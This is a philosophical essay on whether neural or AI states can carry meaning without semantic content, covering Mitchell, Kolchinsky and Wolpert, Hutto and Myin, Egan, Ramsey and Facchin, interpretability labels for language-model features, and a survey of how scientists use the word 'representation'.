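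The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell has proposed that brain researchers start from significance too. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, his 2026 paper criticises the practice of matching patterns of nerve impulses with the things they supposedly represent. He proposes that researchers first identify which relations between an organism and its environment are meaningful to it, for example because they are good or bad for its continued existence. The question of what a neuron represents then becomes a set of more ordinary questions about how the animal behaves, how it learns and how it evolved.

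For the frog, this means starting from its need for food and asking how the detector's firing helps meet that need. Researchers don't have to choose between *fly* and *small dark thing* before doing experiments.

Mitchell also thinks that significance has causal effects. According to *Naturalising Agent Causation*, which he wrote with Henry Potter, neural patterns have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean" to the organism. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* illustrates the idea with an animal that learns to approach when it hears a tone, because the tone comes before a reward. When experimenters then pair the tone with punishment, the animal learns to avoid it. The signal from the auditory cortex is unchanged, but another part of the brain now interprets it differently.

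The word "solely" is too strong, since the signal also needs the right physical effects on the next neurons. It is also hard to describe the switch without reintroducing content. On the first trial after the switch, the tone is bad for the animal, but the animal treats it as good, approaches, and gets punished. The obvious explanation is that the animal expects a reward and its expectation is false. Someone who wants significance without content has to say instead that the animal has an old habit that no longer suits its circumstances.

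Mitchell himself keeps the idea of representation. In *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*, an essay in The Transmitter on the *umwelt* (the world as an animal experiences it), he treats relevance as a filter on what an animal can think about. A nematode, for instance, can't think about distant objects because it can't detect them.

### Measuring significance

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much a system's information matters to it. They compare how well the system keeps itself going in its actual surroundings with how well it would do if someone scrambled the correlations between the two. Their standard measure of viability is the negative of Shannon entropy:

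*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system will be in state *x* at the end of the period. *V* is high if the system is almost certain to stay within a few states, as a living body must, and low if it could be in any of a great many, like a heap of dust. The value of the information is the difference that scrambling makes:

Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble within a year, so the rocks' correlations with their surroundings have almost no value. The same is true of moving a hurricane to another patch of warm ocean for an hour, even though a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to a different forest, because its memories no longer match the hiding places.

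The framework allows other measures of viability, and survival rates make the arithmetic easier. Suppose each bird has hidden its food in one of four trees, all equally likely, and has time to search only one. A bird that picks the right tree has a 90% chance of surviving the winter, and any other bird has a 10% chance. Birds that remember the tree survive 90% of the time. If we scramble their memories, they pick the right tree one time in four, and their survival rate is

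0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30

So the information raises the bird's survival by 60 percentage points. Remembering one tree out of four takes two bits. If we blur the memory so that it only narrows the choice to two trees, survival falls to 50%, so the bird needs both bits. Suppose the bird also uses a third bit to remember whether the leaf on top of the food was red or yellow. Scrambling that bit doesn't affect survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would say that two of the three bits are meaningful, and that the bird's "semantic efficiency" is two thirds.

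They call what they measure semantic information, but it isn't semantic in the sense of being true or false. They define the content of a memory as the set of probabilities for the surroundings given that memory, after scrambling everything that makes no difference to survival. Suppose squirrels have robbed one hiding place in ten. Then the content of a bird's memory of the oak is a 90% chance of food there, whether or not that bird has been robbed. The theory therefore gives no sense in which a robbed bird's memory is wrong.

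Information can also have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The harm comes from what the bacterium does with the information.

The measure's result depends on where we draw the system's boundary, how long we watch it and which conditions we start from. It also depends on equating what matters to an organism with its survival. Pacific salmon use smell to find the stream where they hatched, then spawn there and die. A measure of individual survival would give this information zero or negative value, though biologists would not call it meaningless to the salmon. Counting offspring would fix the problem, but someone would have to choose to count offspring instead of survival.

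### Whether aiming is already content

A frog's snap at a fly succeeds only if there is food in front of its tongue. Critics of contentless directedness say that this condition is already a content, if a thin one. It doesn't help to reply that the frog is acting and not describing anything, because commands and desires have semantic content even though they don't describe anything. If the frog's state is directed at food in the sense that it succeeds only when the frog gets food, it seems to have the same kind of content as a command or desire.

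Enactivists reply that a heart, like a door key, can succeed or fail without having content. Hutto and Myin think content requires a different kind of standard, which creatures acquire when they learn to make claims. They quote Huw Price, who says that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves." Someone who wrongly says there is food in the fridge may have to retract the claim, even if making it did them no harm.

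The comparison with hearts creates a problem for Ur-intentionality, though. If an evolved function is enough for having a target, hearts are directed at blood and there is nothing especially mental about directedness. Hutto and Myin can say that only whole organisms have targets, but that doesn't explain what a frog has that a heart lacks. If the answer is that the frog keeps track of the fly and anticipates where it will go, many cognitive scientists will say that the frog represents the fly's position. *Behaviourism Redux*, a reply to Hutto and his co-author Glenda Satne, objects more bluntly that people have tried contentless intentionality before and it doesn't work.

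Hutto and Myin also have to explain how minds without content came to have it. They say that social practices of making claims produced it. This would be circular if taking part in such practices already required content, so they argue that creatures can learn from and imitate each other with Ur-intentionality alone. Critics object that if covariation and function can't produce content in one animal, it is unclear how they could do so in a group. Hutto and Myin answer that anthropology and developmental psychology offer more resources for an explanation. Thompson calls this "a proposal for an account," which is fair, because Hutto and Myin say little about how a noise that merely affects others becomes a claim that can be false.

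Hutto and Myin think representation requires content, so they deny that frogs and bacteria have either. They offer meaning without content, in the sense that sugar matters to a bacterium or a fly is a frog's target, but this meaning isn't representational. Even if they are right about these organisms, they haven't found a representation that means something without having content.

### What can matter to an artefact

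Kolchinsky and Wolpert intend their measure for any physical system, living or not. They reject theories that start from a goal someone else chose for the system, because the information then has meaning for that person and not for the system. This reasoning would rule out explaining what matters to a language model simply by citing the score its developers trained it to improve.

For such a model, the result of their own measure may depend on the length of time considered. If we scramble the link between its activations and the user's question for an hour, its answers become useless but the stored model is unharmed, so the information has no value for its survival. If we scramble the link for a year, the company would probably withdraw the model, and the same information would count as valuable. An enactivist will say that this is the wrong kind of dependence, because the company maintains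 the model and the model doesn't maintain itself. On Thompson's view, then, nothing matters to the model, though he allows that a robot may someday be autonomous and adaptive as organisms are. Hutto and Myin's account depends on history instead, so it leaves more room for a trained system to have targets, though whether training gives an AI system goals is a separate question.

Writers on moral status disagree about how much follows from this. Peter Singer holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. On his view, nobody has a reason to feed a bacterium just because sugar is good for it. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism, conscious or not, has a good of its own and deserves respect for that reason. He contrasted organisms with machines, whose purposes come from the people who make them.

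If nothing can matter to a system that doesn't maintain itself, then switching off a language model can't be bad for the model. But someone could accept that today's models don't maintain themselves and still reject that premise. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that either consciousness or sufficiently robust agency might be enough for an AI system to matter morally, and neither obviously requires a metabolism. A robot that repaired itself and looked for its own electricity would have something at stake, as a bacterium does, but Singer would still ask whether it could suffer.

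## Content as a description the explainer supplies

Hutto and Myin think the frog has a target but no content. Egan agrees with them that nobody has derived determinate content from natural facts alone, but she thinks scientists can keep attributing content, including to the frog, as a gloss that helps them present their explanations but is not part of the explanations themselves.

She defends this view in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), and her *Brains Blog* precis of the book summarizes it in three claims. No special relation links a mental state to what it is about. Content isn't essential to a state, so the same state could have had a different content or none. And people always attribute content for some purpose.

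### An adder and an edge filter

Egan describes her adding machine with two mappings. Suppose that it is a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, in which the voltages stay close to whole numbers and the output settles near the sum of the inputs. A *realisation function* groups physical states into the types that matter to how the circuit works. Anything near 2 volts counts as state *s*₂, anything near 3 volts as *s*₃, and so on. Inputs of 2.04 and 2.97 volts are therefore *s*₂ and *s*₃, and they cause an output of about 5 volts, which is *s*₅. An *interpretation function* then assigns the number *n* to each state *s*ₙ, and what the circuit has done is

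2 + 3 = 5

The circuit adds because, for every pair of inputs it can take, the output stands for their sum. But we could also let each state *s*ₙ stand for 2ⁿ. The same inputs then stand for 4 and 8, the same output stands for 32, and the circuit multiplies. Switching interpretations changes nothing in the wires.

Egan calls these numbers *mathematical content*. She distinguishes them from *cognitive content*, which concerns things in the world, such as edges and flies.

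Her main example from real science is a filter that the vision scientist David Marr described in 1982. It takes in the brightness at each point of the image on the retina and helps find where brightness changes sharply. Mathematically, it computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian blurs the image slightly to remove noise, and the Laplacian measures how fast the rate of change in brightness is changing.

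We can imitate this on a row of eight points. To blur the row, we give each point half its own brightness plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Then we add each point's two neighbours and subtract twice the point itself. (At the ends, we assume that the brightness continues unchanged.)

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
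| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output switches from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. Marr called such a switch a zero-crossing.

We can describe the arithmetic without referring to edges, or even to light. A filter in the auditory system could do the same sums on sound, and Egan thinks each of the senses may well have such a filter. So to explain how the filter helps an animal to see, we need facts about the animal's normal environment as well as the function. On Earth, if sharp changes in brightness show up in the same place at several scales of blurring, something physical is usually there, such as the boundary of an object.

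Egan counts these facts as part of the scientific theory, along with the function and the mechanism that computes it. She thinks the three together fully explain how the filter helps the animal see what is where. A scientist who adds that the zero-crossing "represents an edge" is supplying the gloss, which connects the calculations to the question the scientist began with and helps readers keep track of what each stage of processing does.

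The gloss also lets us describe errors. In dim light, a shadow may produce the output that an edge normally produces, and we say that the visual system mistook the shadow for an edge. The filter has computed the same function as always, and has gone wrong only in relation to the task we wanted to explain, which was seeing where objects are.

In *How to think about mental content* (2014), Egan imagines a planet where light behaves differently. A visual mechanism there is a physical duplicate of one on Earth, but its states correlate with shadows, not edges, which happens to help its owners find their way around. A textbook author who wants to sell the same book on both planets could write that both mechanisms represent "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. This label is as scientifically respectable as "edge", but the book sells badly on Earth because readers there want to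 know about edges.

The story shows only that an audience's interests can decide between two labels that both fit. "Shadow" would be a bad label on Earth, however many people wanted to read about shadows, because the mechanism's states don't correlate with shadows there.

### Why the vehicle is real

Egan thinks that representations are real, not useful fictions. Fictional objects can't cause anything, but the voltages in the adder and the firing of neurons do, and they would have the same effects if nobody had ever interpreted them. She compares vehicles, the states that a realisation function picks out, to genes. Molecular biologists group stretches of chemical structure by the proteins they help to produce, and ignore many other chemical details. Genes are real even though picking them out takes some abstraction, and she says the same of vehicles.

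She compares content to the numbers on a thermometer. The readings 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. Likewise, "edge" and "shadow" can pick out the same internal state on the two planets.

*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* criticises this comparison with an older philosophical example. Oscar lives on Earth, and his physical double lives on a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks just like water. The review objects that 212 and 100 stand for one temperature, while Oscar's "water" and his double's "water" stand for two liquids. This objection seems to misread Egan. In her comparison, the liquids correspond to the numbers, and the internal state that Oscar and his double share corresponds to the temperature.

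### Stich, Piccinini and Chomsky

Others had already tried to separate computation from content. Stephen Stich argued in the 1980s that psychologists should classify mental states by their form and causal relations and leave out content. Piccinini also defines computation without content. On his approach, we can say what the adder computes by saying which types of state cause which others, whether or not we assign numbers to them. But he still thinks that brains represent things, so he leaves content out of only the definition of computation, whereas Stich thinks the whole science of the mind can do without it. Neither offers a kind of meaning that isn't semantic, because a state can take part in a computation without meaning anything.

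Noam Chomsky comes closer, because he keeps the word "representation." Egan quotes a 1995 article in which Chomsky denies that there is any meaningful question about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly. He uses "representation" as a technical term for internal structures, which theorists sort by their role in processing. An experimenter can flash images briefly on a screen and make someone see a rotating cube that isn't there. Chomsky thinks a theorist can describe the structure this produces in the visual system without asking what object it represents. Egan traces the idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that a "unicorn picture" is a kind of picture and doesn't require a unicorn.

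This is representation without semantic content, at least in name. But Egan objects that Chomsky has in effect removed the numbers from the adder and gone on calling the voltages representations. On this usage, all the intermediate states of an intelligent system would qualify. She also thinks Chomsky can't do without talk of error, because his theories are about capacities such as understanding speech, and we recognise a capacity partly by when it succeeds and fails. Chomsky could reply that scientists may define their terms as they like, which is true, but calling a structure a representation would then no longer imply that it means anything.

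### Whether the gloss can stay outside the theory

In a comment on Egan's precis, a reader named Wolfgang objected that scientists begin with a capacity, such as catching prey or seeing an edge, and that describing the capacity already involves content. Their choice of capacity then determines which correlations they look for. He argued that interpretation is therefore part of the theory from the start, rather than a description added later to a neutral mechanism.

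Egan accepted that the thing to be explained is described in terms of content, but denied that the explanation must contain content too. She makes a similar point in *Explaining Representation*, where she says that the question comes from common sense and the theory must eventually "double back" to show that it has answered that question. This seems right as far as it goes. Biochemists began by asking what makes things alive and answered with molecules that aren't alive. Wolfgang is also right that scientists' interests affect which correlations they study, but this doesn't make the correlations any less real.

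The explainer is harder to account for. Explainers attribute content by thinking about edges and frogs, and those thoughts seem to have content already. Egan applies her account to beliefs as well. On her view, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a state of that person, much as we use a number to pick out a temperature. But then the scientist's thoughts about edges also get their content from a gloss, and so do the thoughts of whoever supplies that gloss. Egan can say that interpreting is one more causal process, which science may explain without mentioning content. She would still have to explain what makes that process interpreting, and Hutto and Myin face a similar problem in explaining how noises become claims.

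In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Chirimuuta questions whether science casts any doubt on content. Scientists who explain the mind only by its causes decide from the start to leave content out, so its absence from their theories is not a discovery and doesn't show that content is less real than causes.

Chirimuuta also quotes a passage from the book in which Egan writes that science can explain how an organism's activity is directed at things in the world, but that this directedness doesn't come with correctness conditions. The gloss adds those conditions. So a state has causes, effects and a part in directing behaviour, and the gloss gives it ordinary semantic content. The state doesn't have a special, non-semantic kind of representational meaning either before or after the gloss is added.

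### Whether the vehicle depends on content

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, attack the other half of Egan's view. They point out that nobody can identify the vehicles in a brain just by looking at its activity. Experimenters search for signals that correlate with something, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat that thing as the content. Further experiments may lead them to revise the vehicle as well as the content. They may decide, for example, that the timing of a cell's impulses matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies argue that if scientists need content to find vehicles, Egan can't treat the vehicles as real and the content as an extra, and should be either a realist or a pragmatist about both.

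In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan distinguishes the cue from the content. The cue is an objective condition that correlates with the signal, and this correlation is part of the theory. A guess about content may help a scientist discover a vehicle, but it doesn't follow that the vehicle has that content essentially. This is a good reply to an argument about discovery, because even an inaccurate guess can lead to a real vehicle.

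Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that what a device's voltages represent helps to determine what it computes. His argument does not rely on claims about discovery. He describes an electronic gate whose output is high if at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage stands for *true*, the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for *true*, it computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir then imagines connecting the gate to two touch sensors and a mechanical arm. With one set of connections, the arm moves when either sensor detects pressure, which OR explains. With another, it moves only when both do, which AND explains. If content is a gloss supplied by the explainer, then on this argument computation is partly a gloss too.

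Egan answers, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the two cases differ causally because the gate receives different voltages in each. Once we have described how the gate responds to each voltage, there is no further question that we need content to answer.

This defends realism about the gate, but not the claim that it computes one function rather than the other. AND and OR look like two descriptions of a single causal pattern, as adding and multiplying were for the circuit. Egan holds that mathematical content is essential to a computational mechanism, but she says that scientists have practical reasons for attributing it. Her realism is therefore more convincing for physical states and their causal relations than for the mathematics. The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* argues that even the vehicles are in doubt, since the mathematics of Marr's filter assumes an infinite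 precision that nothing in a brain could have. But the vehicles can be real even if the mathematics idealizes them, just as a planet is real even if its orbit isn't a perfect ellipse.

### Whether a vague content is still a content

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, doubts that "mathematical content" is content at all, since we can map a system's states to numbers without supposing that it represents numbers. Orlandi's main complaint is with Egan's argument from indeterminacy. Even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests.

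Piccinini's point about the frog supports Orlandi and also applies to the filter. If random electrical noise produces a zero-crossing in an evenly lit part of the image, the output is wrong whether it means *edge*, *shadow* or *change in brightness*. Egan would reply that the task of seeing sets the standard, but a teleosemanticist would answer that evolution, not the scientist, set that task.

Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says the same state could have had a different content. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Similarly, the filter in the eye and its counterpart in the ear perform the same computation, but they may still be different kinds of state if they serve different purposes.

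Finally, Orlandi asks why attributions of content work so well. If we say someone believes it's raining, we pick out the state that makes them fetch an umbrella, not one that makes them laugh uncontrollably. A realist can explain this by saying the state represents rain. Egan would have to appeal to her requirement that content fit the facts. She says, for instance, that we may interpret a system's states as representing share prices only if they track the market, which requires a causal connection to it. But the more the facts constrain a gloss, the less her view differs from that of a realist who accepts vague contents.

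### What "this activation represents Paris" would mean

Suppose researchers find a pattern in a language model's activations that is strong when the text is about Paris, and label it "Paris." *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that researchers use "feature" both for a component of a model and for what that component responds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "The Paris feature" could therefore mean either the pattern itself (the vehicle) or its supposed content.

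They also disagree about what the vehicle is. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a feature may be a single artificial neuron, a direction in the space of activations, a node in a circuit, or an element learned by a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to break activations down into simpler parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that there is more than one way to do this, so another team might divide the same activations differently and find no single Paris feature. This is Mace and Roskies's problem in a new setting. However, Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* mentions features that have no human labels, which suggests that researchers can sometimes find a candidate vehicle before they have a gloss for it.

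In The Brains Blog's *Symposium* on her book, Egan wrote that someone can interpret a brain state as representing Paris, and that many relations between the state and the city may motivate this interpretation. If we apply her view to the model, the label is a useful description and doesn't report a further fact about what the activation means.

A description the explainer supplies can still be a bad one. If the activation is strong for "the French capital" and weak for the town of Paris in Texas, then "the word *Paris*" is a worse label than "Paris, France." How the model uses the activation matters too. If later layers use it only to answer questions about capitals, "capital of France" may be a better label than "Paris."

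Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, thinks such facts can do more to settle the choice of description than Egan allows. A neuroscientist might say some cells represent faces, or two dots above a curved line. Egan thinks "face" is chosen because readers find it more natural. Using a 2017 study of face recognition by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, Heemskerk argues that the choice depends on what the system can tell apart and what it can decode from the cells' activity. If the cells distinguish one person's face from another's, "two dots above a curved line" leaves out something the system uses.

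Tests like these could rule out many labels for the activation without singling one out. Someone who wants to stop the model from discussing Paris may find the label "Paris" most useful, and someone studying how it answers geography questions may prefer "capital of France." Egan would say that both labels can be right. A realist would have to find a reason to prefer one, or say that the activation's content is too vague to decide between them.

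## Whether a state without content is a representation

Egan and her realist critics disagree about where an activation's content comes from, but the content they have in mind is ordinary semantic content. The candidates that avoid semantic content, such as carried information and Hutto and Myin's targets, have so far fallen short of being representations. There may be a general reason for this. Putting together demands that Ramsey and others make separately gives this argument:

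1. A state is a representation only if its being about something helps explain what it does.
2. A state is about something only if there is a standard that it can fail to meet.
3. Such a standard is a semantic property, like having a condition for being true, accurate or fulfilled.
4. So no representation has a purely non-semantic meaning.

According to the argument, if frogs or language models have representations, those representations have semantic content. The argument doesn't show that they have any. Unlike the charge that "non-semantic representation" is a contradiction in terms, it rests on claims that someone could have reasons to reject.

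### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, supports the first premise with an analogy from astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the stars circled the Earth every day, and solid spheres explained why they kept their places relative to one another. Copernicus had the Earth spin instead, so the stars could stand still and nothing needed to hold them. He and others kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have done much the same with representations. The idea helped explain thinking in older theories, which treated it as the manipulation of symbols. Researchers then carried the idea over to neural networks and neuroscience, where he thinks it mostly explains nothing.

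A state can help explain something without doing so as a representation, and Ramsey says what matters is "explanatory work qua representation." He imagines a theorist who claims that representations cause most diseases, but who uses the word to mean viruses and bacteria. These "representations" explain a great deal, but they do so by infecting people, so the theory doesn't really contain any representations.

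Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, divides the job description challenge into two demands. A representation must have content, and it must function as a representation inside the system. Theories like Dretske's and Millikan's address the demand for content. Philosophers usually try to meet the demand for function by analogy. If a pattern in the brain works much as a map works for a traveller, it functions as a representation. If it works like a battery, we gain nothing by saying that it represents how much longer a process can run.

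Ramsey mainly targets receptors, states that reliably respond to some condition, as the frog's detector does. Facchin compares them to the firing pin of a gun. If the pin is touching the bullet, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include pins because of this link. The pin therefore carries information about the trigger and has the function of doing so, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger, since it is a causal mediator that passes the trigger's push on to the bullet.

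The comparison is even more persuasive when the pin goes wrong. Some guns fire when dropped because the jolt drives the pin forward. The gun has malfunctioned, but it would be odd to say the pin was mistaken about the trigger. Anyone who says the frog's detector is mistaken about a pellet has to explain what the frog has that the gun lacks. An evolved purpose isn't enough, since the pin has a purpose too.

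Ramsey allows that maps and models function as representations. Facchin doesn't think this shows that structural representations do. He takes the most demanding account of structural representations he can find, Paweł Gładziejewski's, whose requirements are close to Lee and Calder's four conditions. He argues that some receptors meet all of Gładziejewski's requirements. Since receptors are only causal mediators, he concludes that structural representations are too.

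But we could instead conclude that some receptors are representations. The firing pin is a poor candidate because it only passes on a push. A receptor that also guides action by matching its target's structure, works when the target is absent and lets the system detect its own errors is not much like a firing pin. Facchin's argument is a problem for people who accept maps as representations and reject every receptor, but it gives the rest of us little reason to deny that a rat's map is a representation.

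John Krakauer and Ramsey have since applied the challenge to laboratory evidence. They criticise a framework whose latest version appears in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026). The framework characterises representations by how a neural response relates to features of the world and to later effects in the brain. Experimenters can test, for example, whether the response is sensitive to a feature, specific to it, and unaffected by other features. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Krakauer and Ramsey argue in a 2026 paper that such work overstates the benefits of positing representations, because researchers could explain and predict just as much by positing causal mediators. They want a higher standard of evidence, which might depend on how higher-level computations "consume" the state.

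Suppose some of a person's brain cells fire only at faces, whatever the lighting, and the person stops recognising faces when an experimenter silences those cells. A switch triggered by faces would pass the same tests. The cells would be harder to describe as a switch if the brain could reactivate their pattern of firing when no face was in view and compare it with the next face to appear.

Kenneth Aizawa objects that evidence for representations needn't come from correlations, since scientists often infer unseen states to explain observed behaviour, as Thomson did with the songbird. This is a good objection to relying on recordings alone, but it doesn't undermine the first premise. Thomson posited a representation of the adult's song because he thought the fact that it was about that song explained the bird's progress.

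### Using the word more loosely

Machine-learning researchers often reject the first premise in practice. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of thinking about representations. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so any function of some data represents the data, unless its output never changes. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. For instance, the retina's signals contain information about which object is in view, but the brain must process them extensively before it can easily use that information. At Level 3, the system actually uses the state. Baker and colleagues think the levels suit different research, and they don't consider the higher ones more correct.

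Level 1 suits an engineer who wants to compare two layers of a network without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it can't identify misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. But flipping an image doesn't remove any information, so at Level 1 this person's visual states represent the object as well as anyone else's. At Level 1, a person's heart rate also counts as a representation of their excitement.

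Anyone who drops the first premise can therefore find non-semantic representations easily, but finding one tells us very little. Ramsey quotes the psychologist Roitblat, who in 1982 defined a representation as any internal change caused by experience and concluded that the existence of representations was hardly worth disputing. Ramsey replies that we could prove just as easily that machines are conscious, by defining consciousness as electrical activity.

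The loose sense causes trouble when researchers use it to support conclusions that need a stricter one. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) cite as an example the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), who compared models by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another. The match improved as models became bigger and better, even between models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are converging because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

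Landau and Keren accept calling the activations representations for engineering purposes, but they argue that a match between two models doesn't determine what either model represents, or what would count as an error, so it can't show that the models represent reality. The match itself may also be weaker than it looked. A 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues showed that chance matches become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some local similarities remained.

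Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue, in Sprevak and Fallon's summary, that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from those in cognitive science and scientific modelling in semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. If they are right, finding "representations" in a network is no evidence that it has what cognitive scientists attribute to a mind. This is a sensible warning, but the fields are not so clearly separated. Baker and colleagues point out that neuroscientists also report correlations as representations, and that researchers apply the same decoding tests to brain areas and to layers of networks. It is safer to check what the researchers in a particular study mean by the word than to infer its meaning from their field.

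### Information without a standard

A more ambitious defender could keep the first premise and deny that aboutness needs a standard of correctness. Perhaps all it takes for the detector to be about flies is a statistical link with them. That link can't be false, but it explains why a frog that relies on the detector catches more flies than one that snaps at random.

The same reasoning would imply that a gun's firing pin is about the trigger, because the pin's link with the trigger explains why the gun is useful. The reasoning also doesn't settle what a state is about. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa discuss the spots of light that people see when they press on their eyes, which appear because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. The cells' activity carries information about both, but scientists say it represents only light,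 because only the response to light is part of how vision normally works.

*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) describes a similar choice in research on face recognition. A cell's activity depends on the face in view and on everything that happens between the face and the cell. Saying that the cell represents the face gives neuroscientists a convenient way to justify studying the face and ignoring the steps in between.

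If we say a retinal cell is about light rather than pressure because vision is for detecting light, we have brought back a standard of correctness. By that standard, a cell that fires because a thumb presses on the eye has signalled light where there was none. The defender can avoid this by refusing to choose between light and pressure. But then the cell is about light, pressure and everything else that correlates with its activity, and saying so explains no more than the correlations do.

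### Failing without being wrong

Hutto and Myin claim that a frog's snap can fail without being false. Hearts and door keys can also fail without being false, so the claim exposes a weakness in the argument.

The argument doesn't refute Hutto and Myin, because "standard" can be read in two ways. If it covers every kind of failure, then it is easy to accept that aboutness requires a standard, but the standard needn't be semantic, as with hearts. If it covers only being false, inaccurate or unfulfilled, then a standard is semantic by definition, and the second premise amounts to the claim that nothing can be about anything without semantic content, which is what they deny.

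It doesn't have to, since they agree that the frog's directedness isn't representation. We can replace the second premise with the narrower claim that a state's being about something makes it a representation only if the state can get that thing wrong or, if it is more like a command, go unfulfilled. Ramsey supports this by pointing out that theorists posit representations partly to explain some faulty behaviour as the result of a false representation. If a technical notion of representation ruled out misrepresentation, he says, we would conclude that the state it described was doing some job other than representing.

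Requiring a representation to be adequate for a purpose, instead of accurate, doesn't remove the need for accuracy, because the purpose only determines which inaccuracies matter. The map of the London Underground distorts distances, but it serves passengers well because it is right about which stations are on which lines. If it showed a train stopping at a station that the train in fact passes, that inaccuracy would explain why a passenger ended up in the wrong place.

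A defender of this route needs an example of a state that guides behaviour as a map does but whose failures we can fully explain without saying that it got anything wrong. We can explain in that way why the bacterium swims towards D-fucose, but nothing in the cell works much like a map.

*From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, a contribution to a symposium on The Brains Blog, casts doubt on this way of arguing by claiming that philosophers have compared inner representations too closely with public ones. It holds that this has led to misplaced worries about, for instance, whether content is determinate. That complaint is fair if someone insists that a brain state must be just like a map. But beliefs, the usual examples of mental representation, can be false too, so the possibility of error doesn't come only from maps and sentences.

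### Leaving the standard to the gloss

Egan offers another way out, since on her view the standard comes from the gloss, which is a useful description of a real representation. Facchin uses "gloss" as a complaint. He says that calling the metal strip in a thermostat a representation puts a "semantic gloss" on a device we already understand without it, which he sees as a reason to stop calling such a device a representation.

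Egan can keep the word "representation" only if she rejects the first premise, at least as a requirement on scientific theories. She then has no deep reason to deny that a thermostat represents the temperature. She can say that a gloss helps us less with a thermostat than with a visual system, whose calculations are hard to follow without one. But that is a difference in how much help we need, and a complicated enough thermostat would remove it. In any case, the content that a gloss supplies is semantic.

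### What researchers mean by the word

Ramsey tests theories against what we would naturally call a representation, so it helps to know what researchers call one. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read four short stories about experiments that recorded how the brain responds to pictures, such as faces and houses. After each story, they rated how strongly they agreed with six descriptions of the brain's activity, on a seven-point scale. Three implied that the activity stood for something (it *represented* the stimulus, was *about* it or *identified* it), two were causal (it *responded to* the stimulus or *processed* it), and the last was that it *carried information* about the stimulus.

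A large majority of respondents said elsewhere in the survey that cognition involves representations. But when the neuroscientists and psychologists read about particular brain activity, on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the stimulus. Most of their answers were near the middle, so the average didn't come from two opposed camps. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

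Three of the stories came in two versions, to see what would change people's answers:

- It made very little difference whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area.
- Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if the area responded only to faces than if it responded to houses as well. The survey found no clear effect for neuroscientists.
- Adding that the area belonged to a wider network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether people said "represents."

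In the remaining story, a brain area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a misrepresentation. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended not to call it one, though philosophers were less reluctant. Favela and Machery suggest that the scientists' concept may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs like smoke, which can't misrepresent. They think the concept should be either reformed or eliminated, but don't choose between the two.

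The result about error is weaker evidence than it first appears. Someone who isn't sure that a brain area represents faces has no reason to say that it misrepresents a house as a face. The survey shows that scientists don't automatically apply the idea of misrepresentation to a neural response, so the argument's second premise can't simply be a description of how they talk. But it doesn't show that they believe in representations that can't be wrong. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker makes the related criticism that using a word widely isn't the same as accepting a theory.

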